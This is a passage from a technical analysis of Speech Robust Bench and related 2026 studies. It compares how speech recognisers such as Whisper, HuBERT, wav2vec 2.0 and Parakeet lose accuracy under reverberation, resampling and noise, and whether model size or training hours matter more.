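Shah and colleagues partly deal with this problem by comparing models within a family. The LibriSpeech results are as follows.

| Family | Parameters (millions) | Average WERD (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper (multilingual) | 39, 74, 244, 769, 1,550 | 26.2, 19.8, 9.2, 6.0, 3.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 (960 hours) | 95, 317 | 23.8, 18.9 |
| Parakeet CTC | 600, 1,100 | 6.7, 5.4 |
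| Parakeet RNN-T | 600, 1,100 | 6.1, 4.0 |
| HuBERT | 317, 964 | 10.6, 13.2 |

In every family but HuBERT, the larger model loses less accuracy when the audio is altered. The evidence is especially clear for wav2vec 2.0, where both models learned from the same 960 hours of audiobooks and the larger one does better in all six categories. The Parakeet gains are smaller and mostly in the audio processing category, where doubling the size of the RNN-T model cuts WERD from 11.2 to 5.1 points.

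Whisper shows the largest effect. Its four smaller models were trained the same way, and their WERD falls from 26.2 to 6.0 points as the network grows twentyfold. The step from Medium to Large V2 is less informative because Radford and colleagues also trained Large V2 for longer and used SpecAugment, which blanks out frequency bands and stretches of time in the training spectrograms. About four fifths of Large V2's advantage over Medium comes from audio processing, where its WERD is 6.9 points and Medium's is 19.1. This category includes filters that remove frequency bands, so SpecAugment may explain some of the improvement. The two models are almost level for environmental noise (2.0 and 2.4 points), and Medium is very slightly better for white noise.

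HuBERT is the exception. Its X-Large model has three times as many parameters as Large, was trained on the same 60,000 hours, and has the same 2.1% WER on clean LibriSpeech, but it loses more accuracy when the recordings change. Most of the difference comes from audio processing (18.2 points for X-Large against 11.6 for Large) and white noise (16.3 against 9.1). X-Large is slightly better on spatial acoustics and computer-generated speech. The two models have the same average WERD on the meeting recordings and are within a point on the dinner-party recordings.

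Shah and colleagues call this result surprising and don't explain it. Separate tests suggest that it isn't specific to the benchmark. Radford and colleagues ran both HuBERT models on seven collections of long recordings, including TED talks, company earnings calls and interviews. The WER averages 22.6% for Large and 22.7% for X-Large, so the extra parameters didn't help there either. The larger wav2vec 2.0 model did improve on the smaller one, even though its only transcripts, like HuBERT's, come from 960 hours of audiobooks. The limited transcripts alone may therefore not explain why the larger HuBERT model didn't improve.

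### Why the line for training hours is hard to read

The 23 models fall into three groups by training hours, with large gaps between them.

| Training hours | Models | Median parameters (millions) | Mean WERD | Mean WERD without audio processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960 | DeepSpeech, SpeechT5, wav2vec 2.0 Base and Large | 125 | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| 55,000–85,000 | Canary, four Parakeets, two HuBERTs, two more versions of wav2vec 2.0, MMS | 782 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
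| 563,000–680,000 | Nine versions of Whisper | 244 | 13.7 | 8.6 |

Size and hours both rise sharply from the first group to the second, and WERD falls by more than two thirds. From the second group to the third, hours rise about tenfold, but the median model has less than a third as many parameters and WERD gets worse. If size and hours both helped, the drop in size would offset the benefit of the extra hours, and a line fitted without accounting for size could miss that benefit.

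The slope also depends on how the hours are scaled. On a linear scale, 960 and 60,000 hours are close together compared with 680,000, so the slope of a straight line mostly reflects the difference between Whisper and the other models. The nine Whisper models average 13.7 points of WERD, and the other 14 models average 14.9. A least-squares line through the 23 LibriSpeech averages falls by less than half a point per 100,000 extra hours.

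On a logarithmic scale, the same method gives a substantial drop of about 5 points for every tenfold increase in hours. But the drop shrinks to 1.4 points without DeepSpeech and SpeechT5, two weak models trained on only 960 hours each. The result for size is steadier, with a drop of about 15 points per tenfold increase in parameters when those two models are included and 12 when they aren't. Shah and colleagues' robust method would give somewhat different numbers. These calculations support their view that size is the more dependable predictor, but don't establish that data has little effect.

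The models also differ in whether their training speech was transcribed. Five models in the middle group learned mostly from untranscribed speech: the two HuBERTs, the two versions of wav2vec 2.0, and MMS, a multilingual model with 965 million parameters. Their average WERDs run from 10.1 to 13.6 points. The other five, NVIDIA's Canary and Parakeets, learned from transcribed speech, and their average WERDs run from 4.0 to 7.4 points. The NVIDIA models are larger on the whole, but size can't account for all of the difference. The smaller Parakeets have fewer parameters than HuBERT X-Large, and their WERDs are about half as large.

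The Whisper figures have a similar problem. Shah and colleagues list 563,000 hours for the English-only models, which includes Whisper's translation data. But according to Hugging Face's *whisper small* model card, the English-only models were trained only on speech recognition, so the right number is probably about 438,000. The multilingual models were presumably trained on the same English recordings plus the rest of Whisper's data.

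The multilingual models' extra training hours brought no consistent benefit on altered English. Some white-noise results are missing for the English-only models, but in the categories where both kinds have scores, the English-only version loses less accuracy at three of the four sizes, by 4.2 points for Tiny, 2.1 for Base and 0.7 for Medium. At the Small size, the multilingual model loses 1.6 points less. Total training hours that include other languages, such as Spanish or Japanese, are therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles noisy English.

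### Models of similar size

A better way to examine training hours is to compare models with roughly the same number of parameters. This table shows WERD on LibriSpeech, in points. The average also includes computer-generated speech.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Hours | Average | Environmental noise | White noise | Special effects | Spatial acoustics | Audio processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
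| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 95 | 960 | 23.8 | 18.9 | 36.4 | 20.3 | 26.9 | 30.6 |
| Whisper Base | 74 | 680,000 | 19.8 | 6.6 | 11.0 | 14.8 | 14.5 | 63.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 317 | 960 | 18.9 | 14.4 | 28.2 | 15.8 | 21.8 | 24.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, wider mix | 317 | 63,000 | 13.6 | 10.2 | 15.1 | 15.4 | 16.9 | 18.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, self-trained | 317 | 60,000 | 12.6 | 9.2 | 17.1 | 12.4 | 14.4 | 16.9 |
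| HuBERT Large | 317 | 60,000 | 10.6 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 12.3 | 15.0 | 11.6 |
| Whisper Small | 244 | 680,000 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 27.9 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 0.6B | 600 | 64,000 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| Whisper Medium | 769 | 680,000 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 19.1 |

The three versions of wav2vec 2.0 Large are the most closely matched models, since they have the same network. One was trained on 960 hours of audiobooks and has an average WERD of 18.9 points. The self-trained version, with 60,000 hours, averages 12.6 and does better in every category. However, its training also used pseudo-labelling, so the method changed along with the amount of data.

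The version pre-trained on a wider mix of speech used no self-training and has a WERD of 13.6 points, so most of the improvement was possible without machine-made transcripts. But its pre-training data added new kinds of recording as well as more hours, so we can't tell how much the added hours contributed.

Even so, the wav2vec 2.0 results allow a rough comparison between the two kinds of scale. Going from Base to Large, with 3.3 times the parameters and the same data, lowers WERD by 4.9 points. Going from Large to the wider-mix version, with 66 times the hours and the same network, lowers it by 5.3. On Radford and colleagues' seven collections of long recordings, average plain WER also falls by just under 5 points at each step, from 32.6% for Base to 27.8% for Large and 23.0% for the wider-mix version. In this family, more data clearly helped, but a similar gain took a far larger increase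 in hours than in parameters. Most of the added audio had no human transcript, so transcribed hours might well help more.

In the next pair, Whisper Small has about a quarter fewer parameters than HuBERT Large and 11 times as many training hours. Its average WERD is only slightly lower, at 9.2 points against 10.6, but the models differ much more within individual categories. Whisper loses less than half as much accuracy as HuBERT to environmental noise (4.0 points against 9.0) and spatial acoustics (6.5 against 15.0), but more than twice as much to audio processing (27.9 against 11.6).

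The two models also differ in the kind of training audio, their use of transcripts and their output design. HuBERT's training included LibriSpeech, which may help it on altered versions of the same kind of speech. It has no such advantage on altered TED talks, where Whisper's lead grows: its average WERD is 8.8 points, compared with 14.0 for HuBERT.

The smallest models show the same pattern. Whisper Base has a lower WERD than wav2vec 2.0 Base under noise, echo and special effects, but about double the WERD under audio processing. If audio processing is excluded, each Whisper model loses about half as much accuracy as its counterpart. Whisper Small loses 5.5 points and HuBERT Large loses 10.4, while Whisper Base loses 11.1 and wav2vec 2.0 Base loses 22.4. Most of this advantage disappears in an average over all categories, and therefore in a regression line based on such averages.

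All the multilingual Whisper models learned from the same collection of recordings, but their WERD for audio processing is 63.6 points for Base, 27.9 for Small and 19.1 for Medium. The larger networks evidently got more out of the same audio, so a lack of suitable training recordings can't be the only cause of Whisper's weakness in this category. The category includes resampling, on which HuBERT Large had already beaten Whisper in results reported for the first version of the benchmark.

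At a somewhat larger size, the advantage of Whisper's data is hard to see in the average WERD, which is 6.1 points for the smaller Parakeet RNN-T and 6.0 for Whisper Medium. Parakeet has about a fifth fewer parameters and was trained on less than a tenth of Whisper's total hours, or about a seventh of its English recognition hours.

The two models differ in their strengths, training data and output designs. Parakeet copes better with audio processing, while Whisper loses less than half as much accuracy as Parakeet to special effects and spatial acoustics. Whisper Medium's WER also rises less from clean LibriSpeech to recordings of real gatherings, by 4.4 points for meetings and 7.7 for dinner parties. Someone transcribing speech in an echoing room would have good reason to prefer Whisper, but the two averages don't show this.

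## Did models trained on less data beat Whisper on reverberation and resampling?

In the first version of Speech Robust Bench, from March 2024, Shah and colleagues reported that two models with about a tenth of Whisper's training hours outperformed Whisper Large V2 on both reverberation and resampling. In the published version, Whisper has a large lead over the same two models on the category that includes reverberation and a smaller lead on the category that includes resampling. The change of metric probably explains part of this reversal but can't explain all of it. However, the published version also has a new result in which the larger Parakeet RNN-T, trained on a similarly small amount of data, beats Whisper on the resampling category.

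### How a room alters speech

A microphone in a room picks up a voice directly, then copies of it, usually weaker, that have bounced off the walls, floor and furniture. A room impulse response (RIR) describes this pattern. It is what the microphone would record if someone made one extremely short click.

A digital recording of speech can be treated as a long row of such clicks, each with its own height. To simulate a room, software replaces every click with a copy of the RIR, scaled to that height, and adds the copies together. This operation is called convolution, and the open-source toolkit SpeechBrain uses it to add reverberation:

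y[n] = h[0] × x[n] + h[1] × x[n−1] + h[2] × x[n−2] + …

Here x is the clean recording, h is the RIR and y is the result. Suppose x is 10, 6, 2 and h is 1, 0, 0.5, which means the direct sound is followed two steps later by a reflection at half strength. Then y is 10, 6, 7, 3, 1. The third value of y is 7 because the reflection of the first value of x (5) is added to the third value of x (2). A real RIR is much longer. At 16,000 measurements per second, one that lasts a second has 16,000 values.

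Reverberation is difficult for a speech recogniser because the interfering sound is the speaker's own voice. The tail of one syllable overlaps with the next, and it sounds far more like speech than the noise of a fan does.

The usual measure of severity is reverberation time, or RT60, the time a sound takes to fall by 60 dB, which is a thousandth of its original amplitude. Sabine's formula estimates it from the size of the room and how much sound its surfaces absorb:

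RT60 = 0.161 × volume ÷ (surface area × absorption)

A room measuring 5 by 4 by 3 metres has a volume of 60 cubic metres and a surface area of 94 square metres. If its surfaces absorb 10% of the sound that hits them, its RT60, the time reverberation takes to fall by 60 decibels, is about 1.03 seconds. If carpets and curtains raise absorption to 40%, RT60 falls to about 0.26 seconds. A syllable lasts roughly a fifth of a second. In that time, the reverberation from the previous syllable falls to about a quarter of its original amplitude in the bare room and about a two-hundredth in the furnished room.

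Shah and colleagues use Sabine's formula to sort simulated rooms into four levels of severity, with average reverberation times of 0.27, 0.58, 0.99 and 1.33 seconds. For RIRs recorded in real rooms, they use SRMR, a score that compares the slow changes in loudness typical of speech with the faster ones that reverberation adds. For each test recording, they pick a random RIR from the level being tested.

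The third test in the spatial acoustics category adds a single echo, a copy of the speech at about 30% of its volume. This is much simpler than room reverberation, which consists of thousands of overlapping reflections, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

### What resampling removes

A recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so lowering the rate lowers this limit. At 16,000 measurements per second, the limit is 8,000 Hz.

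| Share of original rate | Measurements per second | Highest frequency kept | Effect on speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 12,000 | 6,000 Hz | Removes part of the hiss in "s" |
| 0.5 | 8,000 | 4,000 Hz | Removes most of that hiss, much as an ordinary phone line does |
| 0.25 | 4,000 | 2,000 Hz | Also removes a resonance that helps to tell "ee" from "oo" |
| 0.125 | 2,000 | 1,000 Hz | Leaves little beyond the pitch and the lowest part of the vowels |

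Software has to remove the higher frequencies before it drops measurements. Otherwise they reappear as lower frequencies, so a 5,000 Hz tone measured 8,000 times per second looks exactly like a 3,000 Hz tone. PyTorch's example code for torchaudio, the audio library that Shah and colleagues use, applies a filter at half the new rate before resampling.

The effect of resampling also depends on whether the audio is then returned to its original rate. The recognisers in the benchmark are generally built for audio with 16,000 measurements per second. If a model processed audio with 8,000 per second as if it had 16,000, the speech would in effect be twice as fast and an octave too high, which is a different test. Shah and colleagues name the torchaudio function they used for resampling, but their description doesn't mention returning the audio to its original rate.

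Shah and colleagues' quality scores suggest that the resampled audio played at normal speed. PESQ penalises timing changes heavily, giving speech played a quarter faster a penalty of 83.7. Resampling to half the original rate gets a penalty of only 18.0, close to the 20.3 for a low-pass filter at 4,000 Hz, which removes the same frequencies. The penalties for harsher resampling are also about what one would expect from a low-pass filter. Unless Shah and colleagues prepared the audio for PESQ separately, the recognisers probably heard muffled speech at normal speed.

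### The first version's counterexamples

HuBERT Large and the self-trained version of wav2vec 2.0 Large were the two models that beat Whisper. Each has about a fifth of Whisper Large V2's parameters and was trained on less than a tenth as many hours of audio, so these results are evidence against the idea that larger models and more training data improve robustness.

Shah and colleagues scored the models by normalised word error rate (NWER), which divides a model's WER by that of the older recogniser DeepSpeech on the same audio. HuBERT Large did better than Whisper on six perturbations:

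- amplification
- phasing, a sweeping studio effect
- resampling
- RIRs
- slower tempo
- voice conversion, in which software speaks the transcript in another person's voice

The self-trained wav2vec 2.0 did better than Whisper on room impulse responses (RIRs), resampling and tempo changes. Neither list includes echo or the filters that remove high or low frequencies, so Whisper was presumably already ahead on those.

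The first version also had a counterexample in Spanish, where a wav2vec 2.0 model outperformed Whisper Large V2. Its developers had pre-trained it on several languages and then trained it to transcribe Spanish. It has 315 million parameters and was trained on 54,350 hours of audio. Shah and colleagues wrote that Whisper had 33% more parameters, but according to their own list of models it has nearly five times as many, which makes the result more striking. The training hours are less informative because both totals include many languages and don't show how much Spanish was in either model's training data.

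Shah and colleagues suggested that self-training and discrete representations (a fixed set of sound categories, such as HuBERT's clusters) might help with robustness. That would explain how a model could do well with less data, and more data could still be useful.

### The published scores

The table below gives WER on clean audio and WER degradation (WERD), in percentage points, for three categories of perturbation. The categories are spatial acoustics, which includes RIRs; audio processing, which includes resampling; and special effects, which includes phasing and tempo.

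| Recordings | Model | Clean WER | Spatial acoustics | Audio processing | Special effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Whisper Large V2 | 3.9% | 3.0 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| LibriSpeech | HuBERT Large | 2.1% | 15.0 | 11.6 | 12.3 |
| LibriSpeech | wav2vec 2.0 Large, self-trained | 1.8% | 14.4 | 16.9 | 12.4 |
| TED talks | Whisper Large V2 | 12.1% | 4.0 | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| TED talks | HuBERT Large | 14.7% | 17.5 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
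| TED talks | wav2vec 2.0 Large, self-trained | 13.5% | 18.8 | 27.6 | 17.2 |
| Spanish audiobooks | Whisper Large V2 | 5.8% | 2.0 | 14.1 | 4.0 |
| Spanish audiobooks | wav2vec 2.0 Large, Spanish | 6.8% | 26.3 | 21.2 | 19.0 |

Whisper now loses the least accuracy in every comparison. Each rival loses more than four times as much on spatial acoustics and special effects, but the gap is smaller on audio processing. The Spanish ranking has also reversed, and Whisper loses less than a tenth as much accuracy as the Spanish wav2vec 2.0 model on spatial acoustics.

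Whisper also beats Canary, which NVIDIA trained on 85,000 hours of data, on spatial acoustics. Canary's WER rises by 9.3 points on altered LibriSpeech, 10.9 on Spanish audiobooks and 10.0 on French ones, while Whisper's rises by 3.0, 2.0 and 5.7. Shah and colleagues note that Canary does much worse than Whisper on the echo and real-room tests in particular.

Whisper's advantage over Canary is smaller for audio processing that removes frequencies than for reverberation. Whisper leads clearly in English (6.9 points against 12.3) and narrowly in Spanish (14.1 against 16.4), but the two are almost level in French (15.5 for Whisper and 15.2 for Canary).

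### What the category averages leave open

HuBERT Large could have beaten Whisper on one of the three spatial acoustics tests despite doing worse on average, but the large gap between their averages makes this difficult. On LibriSpeech, Whisper lost an average of 3.0 points of accuracy and HuBERT Large lost 15.0. If the three tests count equally, those averages mean totals of 9 and 45 points. To lose less than Whisper on simulated rooms, HuBERT would have to lose under 9 points there and more than 36 on real rooms and echo together, which is possible. To lose less on both kinds of room, it would have to lose more than 36 points on the echo alone, which seems unlikely because the echo is a single quiet copy of the speech.

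Resampling is harder to judge because it is one of four tests in its category, and the totals are much closer, at about 28 points for Whisper and 46 for HuBERT. HuBERT could lose fewer points than Whisper on resampling, say 8 against 12, and still have the higher total if it did badly on amplification or filters. The tabulated averages don't show resampling separately, so a reader would need the paper's chart of individual perturbations.

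The first version's claim does hold for the smaller Whisper models, at least for audio processing as a whole. Whisper Medium was trained on the same 680,000 hours as Large V2, but its WER rises by 19.1 points on LibriSpeech and 22.9 on TED talks. HuBERT Large's WER rises less on both (11.6 and 19.9), with less than half the parameters and a tenth of the training hours. The self-trained wav2vec 2.0 has a smaller increase than Medium on LibriSpeech (16.9) but a larger one on TED talks (27.6).

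So the web audio alone can't explain why Large V2 beats HuBERT in this category. Large V2's size, longer training and use of SpecAugment may all have contributed.

### Why did the ranking change?

Between the two versions, Shah and colleagues changed the metric, redefined the severity of room impulse responses (RIRs) and added datasets. Readers have to infer the effect of each change from the scores.

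The change of metric is the easiest to assess. NWER includes the errors a model makes on clean audio, and Whisper makes about twice as many of these on LibriSpeech as either of the other models. The published metric, normalised WER degradation (NWERD), subtracts them.

The next table uses real error rates on clean audio and invented scores on resampled audio to show how much this can matter.

| Share of original rate | DeepSpeech WER | Whisper WER | HuBERT WER | Whisper NWER | HuBERT NWER |
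|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 16% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4.2% | 2.8% | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.125 | 100% | 36.0% | 45.0% | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Average | 46.5% | 13.3% | 14.8% | 0.25 | 0.23 |

HuBERT has a better average NWER than Whisper, even though it makes more errors overall. Its lead comes from the two mildest resampling settings, where DeepSpeech makes so few errors that a small difference between the models changes the ratio a lot. HuBERT is ahead at those settings only because it was more accurate before resampling, which raises its WER by 0.3 and 0.7 points and Whisper's by 0.1 and 0.3.

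Subtracting each model's errors on clean audio reverses the ranking. Whisper's word error rate rises by an average of 9.4 points (its WERD), compared with 12.7 for HuBERT. The published quality penalties for resampling give normalized values (NWERDs) of about 15% for Whisper and 21% for HuBERT.

This could also explain why, in the first version, HuBERT beat Whisper on resampling but apparently not on the low-pass filter, even though both remove high frequencies. In the published version, the filter is harsher than resampling. It keeps frequencies up to 4,000 Hz at its mildest level and only up to 500 Hz at its harshest, compared with 6,000 and 1,000 Hz for resampling. If the first version used the same filter settings, the filter gave HuBERT fewer easy conditions in which its lower error rate on clean audio could help.

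Some of Whisper's errors on clean audio may only be differences in writing style. Radford and colleagues measured a WER of 2.7% for the same model on the same LibriSpeech test after standardising spelling, numbers and abbreviations. Shah and colleagues only remove punctuation and capitals, so Whisper gets an error if it writes "20" where the reference has "twenty". HuBERT learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech, so it uses the same style as the reference. These differences probably account for much of the gap between 2.7% and 3.9%. They would raise Whisper's NWER on every perturbation, but they mostly cancel out in WERD because they occur on both clean and altered audio.

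The metric can't explain every difference between the two versions, though. Voice conversion is a good check because it has no severity levels, and on a single test NWER ranks models in the same order as plain WER. In the published LibriSpeech results, the WER on computer-generated speech is 7.9% for Whisper (3.9% on clean audio plus a rise of 4.0 points), 8.6% for HuBERT Large and 7.3% for the self-trained wav2vec 2.0. On NWER, HuBERT would therefore lose to Whisper, which it beat in the first version. Wav2vec 2.0 would beat Whisper, although voice conversion wasn't among its wins in the first version. These gaps are small, but both orderings have changed, so the recordings or the way Shah and colleagues processed them probably changed too.

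Clean errors explain the reverberation results even less well. With them added back, average WER on the spatial acoustics tests is 6.9% for Whisper, 17.1% for HuBERT Large and 16.2% for the self-trained wav2vec 2.0. A difference of about 2 points on clean speech is small compared with gaps of 9 or 10. HuBERT could still have won on NWER because it did very well in mildly reverberant rooms, but the new definition of severity seems a more likely reason.

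In the first version, Shah and colleagues set the severity of RIRs by signal-to-noise ratio, which presumably measures how loud the reflections are relative to the direct speech, not how long they last. A small tiled bathroom and a large church could have the same ratio, but the church would have a longer reverberation time, and its reflections would run across several words. If the older definition classed many short, easy RIRs as severe, the first version tested milder reverberation, which would have favoured whichever model was most accurate on clean speech.

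The Spanish result also needs another explanation. Whisper makes fewer errors than the Spanish wav2vec 2.0 model on clean audiobooks (5.8% against 6.8%), so counting clean errors should have helped it. Whisper is now far ahead even on plain WER, at 7.8% against 33.1% on spatial acoustics and 19.9% against 28.0% on audio processing. NWER could have produced the first version's ranking from results like these only by giving enormous weight to a few conditions in which wav2vec 2.0 did well. A change in the tests or a mistake in one of the versions is more plausible.

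The added datasets are the least likely cause of the reversal in English, because Whisper leads on altered LibriSpeech even without the TED talks and meeting recordings.

Shah and colleagues kept their general claim after changing the metric to NWERD, writing in a later revision that smaller models trained on less data beat larger ones under several perturbations. The same revision includes an example from the Whisper family, in which Medium did better than Large V2 on white noise, environmental noise and special effects. But those two models were trained on the same number of hours of audio, so the example concerns model size and not the amount of data.

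For reverberation, the published scores are the better guide. Reverberation time is a more meaningful scale than signal-to-noise ratio, WERD measures how much reverberation increases errors, and Whisper's lead is consistent across three languages. The evidence for Whisper's lead on resampling is weaker because it comes from a category average and the margin is much smaller.

### Parakeet against Whisper

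The larger Parakeet RNN-T has about 70% as many parameters as Whisper Large V2. Shah and colleagues list Parakeet's training data as 64,000 hours, less than a tenth of Whisper's total.

The next table compares the two models. WERD is for LibriSpeech alone, and NWERD also includes TED talks.

| Category | Parakeet WERD | Whisper WERD | Parakeet NWERD | Whisper NWERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio processing | 5.1 | 6.9 | 8.7% | 12.7% |
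| White noise | 1.8 | 3.5 | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| Computer-generated speech | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| Environmental noise | 2.6 | 2.0 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Special effects | 3.7 | 1.6 | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| Spatial acoustics | 8.0 | 3.0 | 11.8% | 4.5% |

Parakeet scores best in the first three categories on both metrics. Unlike HuBERT's wins in the first version, these results can't come from a lower error rate on clean speech, because both metrics subtract that rate. They contradict the idea that the model trained on the most hours of audio will be the most robust to every change.

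The category average doesn't show whether Parakeet beats Whisper on resampling itself. The larger Parakeet CTC also beats Whisper on audio processing, with 6.2 points to Whisper's 6.9 on LibriSpeech, so the advantage isn't specific to the RNN-T design.

The two smaller Parakeets, trained on the same number of hours as the larger one, each lose about 11 points on audio processing, considerably more than Whisper Large V2. Parakeet therefore beats Whisper only at the larger size. Larger Whisper models also do better in this category, and the results from both families suggest that model size matters more than training hours when parts of the frequency range are missing.

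On reverberation, by contrast, Whisper does better. Whisper Large V2 loses 3.0 points on spatial acoustics and Whisper Medium loses 3.8, while even the larger Parakeet RNN-T loses 8.0. Size can't explain Medium's lead, because it has fewer parameters than this Parakeet. Shah and colleagues point to the training recordings. They note that OpenAI used no augmentation other than SpecAugment, so Whisper's web audio may have included music, film soundtracks and speech from many kinds of room, which public datasets lack.

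That explanation is plausible, though nobody outside OpenAI can check it. Varied recordings were evidently not enough on their own. Whisper Base, which was trained on the same recordings but has only 74 million parameters, loses 14.5 points on spatial acoustics, about the same as HuBERT Large (15.0) and the self-trained wav2vec 2.0 (14.4). The data probably helped, since Whisper Base matches models four times its size, but only the larger Whisper models were clearly ahead.

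For someone choosing between Parakeet and Whisper, the total number of errors matters more than the increase over clean audio. Parakeet's WER on clean LibriSpeech is 1.6%, 2.3 points lower than Whisper's, and it makes fewer errors in total than Whisper in five of the six categories. Its lead on special effects is only 0.2 points (5.3% against 5.5%), and differences in how the models write numbers and abbreviations could easily explain that. The gap is wider on audio processing, 6.7% against 10.8%. The exception is spatial acoustics, where Parakeet's WER is 9.6% and Whisper's is 6.9%. A company transcribing muffled recordings of people close to the microphone would probably do better with Parakeet, but Whisper is the better choice for lectures recorded in a bare hall.

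## What do other tests of room echo and degraded audio find?

Several studies from 2026 tested speech recognisers on echo, noise, clipping and telephone audio without using Speech Robust Bench. They mostly support that benchmark's finding on model size, since larger Whisper models again lose less accuracy, although it is doubtful that large-v3 improves on Medium. They provide much less evidence on training hours. None clearly shows a model trained on far fewer hours doing better, but hardly any make a comparison that could show this.

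### Five Whisper models in simulated rooms

*Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026) pairs clean LibriSpeech recordings with copies that have echo added. Each copy uses one room impulse response (RIR) and no added noise, so the two recordings in a pair differ only in echo. The paper describes the RIRs as real and measured, but its literature review and a companion paper, *RIR-Mega-Speech* (Goswami, 2026), describe the collection as simulated.

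The table gives results for the 1,600 test pairs. Character error rate (CER) is calculated like WER, but with letters in place of words.

| Whisper model | Reported WER, clean | Reported WER, echo | Rise | CER, clean | CER, echo | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 54.88% | 70.38% | 15.50 | 3.72% | 7.52% | 3.80 |
| Base | 46.50% | 57.94% | 11.44 | 3.08% | 4.88% | 1.80 |
| Small | 35.88% | 43.31% | 7.44 | 2.05% | 3.04% | 0.99 |
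| Medium | 30.06% | 36.00% | 5.94 | 1.90% | 2.38% | 0.48 |
| large-v3 | 29.00% | 31.31% | 2.31 | 3.07% | 4.51% | 1.44 |

The clean scores can't be ordinary word error rates. Radford and colleagues measured 2.7% for Whisper Large V2 on the same LibriSpeech test set. The clean score for Whisper Small is 35.88%, but Goswami's companion paper reports a word error rate of 5.2% for that model on similar recordings.

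All ten figures match whole numbers of recordings out of 1,600 (35.88% is 574, for example), which would be very unlikely by chance. The scoring software probably treated each transcript as one long word, so a single mistake made the whole recording count as wrong. If so, echo raised the number of recordings with a mistake by 248 for Tiny and by 37 for large-v3. The results are still useful, but they aren't comparable with the WER increases in Speech Robust Bench.

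From Tiny to Medium, echo does less damage with each increase in model size, on both measures. OpenAI trained these four models on the same data, so this is good evidence that size helps.

The benefit of moving from Medium to large-v3 is less clear. Large-v3 has the fewest spoiled recordings, but echo raises its CER three times as much as it raises Medium's. In echo, the transcripts that large-v3 gets wrong have about 14% of their characters wrong on average, compared with 7% for Medium. Large-v3 seems to get more recordings completely right but make more errors in the rest, perhaps by inventing or dropping whole phrases. Goswami concludes that larger models are steadily less sensitive to echo, which is true of the reported WER but not of the CER.

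Medium's lower CER is also the result here that comes closest to favoring less training data, since large-v3 was trained on about seven times as many hours of audio, mostly machine-transcribed. But large-v3 is also twice Medium's size, and it does better on the other measure. The test covers only Whisper, so it can't show how a model family trained on different data would do.

The size of the penalty is much less certain than the ranking. The abstract of an earlier version gave a range of 0.12 to 1.07 points, and the current version gives 2.31 to 15.50 without mentioning the change. Neither range agrees well with the companion paper, where Whisper Small's WER rises by 2.5 points, from 5.2% to 7.7%, over 1,500 pairs. That estimate is the best of the three because it has a 95% confidence interval (2.1 to 3.0 points) and a believable WER on clean audio.

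It is also smaller than the 6.5 points that Whisper Small loses on spatial acoustics in Speech Robust Bench, probably because the companion corpus's rooms echo less. Their reverberation time averages 0.44 seconds, compared with 1.33 seconds in that benchmark's harshest simulated rooms. Goswami found that WER rose from about 6% in rooms with reverberation times of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to about 10% at 1.0 to 1.2 seconds.

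### Echo and noise together

Most benchmarks apply one perturbation at a time, but an echoing room usually also has noise from a fan, the street or other people. Goswami added white noise to 500 of the echoing recordings, at signal-to-noise ratios of 10 to 15 dB, and Whisper Small's WER rose from 8% to 31%. In Speech Robust Bench, white noise without echo raises the same model's WER by an average of 5.4 points, even though those tests include ratios as low as 0 dB. The two experiments differ in other ways, but echo and noise together seem to raise WER far more than their separate effects would suggest.

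*FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) studied echo and noise together. The team recorded 15 people reading sentences in a room built to have no echo, then used software to place the voices in 14 furnished rooms with one or two sources of noise. The speakers and sentences stay the same across conditions. The test audio is private, so developers can't train on it.

| Condition | Average WER of 15 leading systems | Best system | Worst system |
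|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the microphone, no echo | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| In a room, noise at 14 dB or better | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| In a room, 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| In a room, 6 dB or worse | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |

The 15 systems perform similarly in the first row, but in the noisiest rooms the worst system makes twice as many errors as the best. Saini and colleagues report averages instead of ranking named systems, because they expect the ranking to change as new models appear. Their results therefore don't show whether the better systems were larger or had more training data.

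They also checked whether simulated rooms can stand in for real ones, which matters for all of these tests. In one office, tested with bare walls, with furniture and with sound-absorbing panels, the average WER was 29.0% with measured RIRs and 27.7% with simulated ones. This is reassuring, but it is only one office, and their simulator models low-frequency sound waves in more detail than the simpler methods many benchmarks use.

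Recognisers make even more errors when more kinds of damage are added. *Mega-ASR* (2026) combines seven effects, including echo, distance, obstruction and gaps in transmission, into 54 mixtures tuned to resemble real recordings. Qwen3-ASR, a recent recogniser that its developers describe as state of the art, has an average WER of 35% on these mixtures.

### What Whisper's size changes as noise rises

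In *SQuTR*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested spoken search queries on topics such as finance and medicine. They turned 37,317 written queries in English and Chinese into synthetic speech in the voices of 200 speakers, then added background noise recorded in places such as cafés, kitchens and metro stations. For Whisper in English, the benefit of a larger model depended on the test conditions.

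| Whisper model | Clean | 20 dB | 10 dB | 0 dB | Rise from clean to 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 10.3% | 10.6% | 12.5% | 26.5% | 16.2 |
| Base | 8.1% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 18.2% | 10.1 |
| Small | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 12.0% | 5.8 |
| Medium | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.5% | 9.7% | 4.5 |
| large-v3 | 3.3% | 4.1% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 4.4 |

Even Tiny loses almost no accuracy at 20 dB, but at 0 dB it loses more than three times as much as Medium. A benchmark with only light noise would therefore not show most of the benefit of a larger model.

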